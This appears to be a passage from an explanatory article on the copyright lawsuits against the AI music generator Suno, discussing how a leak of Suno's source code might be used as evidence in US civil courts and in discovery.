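In November, Chen (2026) reported in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that groups with rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem had also sued Suno.

### The leaked code as evidence

At least two plaintiffs, Gerencia and Round Hill, rely on 404 Media's reporting about the leaked code in their complaints against Suno and Bright Data. Neither is known to have the leaked files.

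Universal and Sony don't appear to have cited the leak. They have little need to, because their experts have already inspected Suno's code and Suno has admitted the YouTube downloads. The leak probably didn't affect the Munich case either, because the hearing took place four months before 404 Media published its story.

A news report can be enough to start a lawsuit, since a complaint needs only plausible allegations, but proving the case takes better evidence. A plaintiff who wanted to use the code would do best to request the original from Suno during discovery, which would avoid most arguments about the theft and also provide the surrounding files and their dates.

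American civil courts can admit stolen files as evidence. The constitutional rule that excludes unlawfully seized evidence applies to the government, not to private hackers. A judge may still exclude the files or penalise a party that took part in the theft, and may protect confidential communications with lawyers. Nothing suggests that any of the companies suing Suno was involved in the breach.

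The party using the files would also have to prove the files were genuine. Suno's statement that the incident involved its old source code would help, but comparing the files with Suno's own copies would be more reliable. The hearsay rule probably wouldn't exclude the engineers' comments, because US courts generally treat what employees write about their work as the employer's own words when the employer's opponent uses it.

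The leak may help newer plaintiffs most by showing them what to request. The confidentiality order in the labels' case limits what Universal and Sony can reveal about Suno's code, but anyone suing Suno can now ask for the files behind "deezer", "pond5_music" or "genius_hq" by name.
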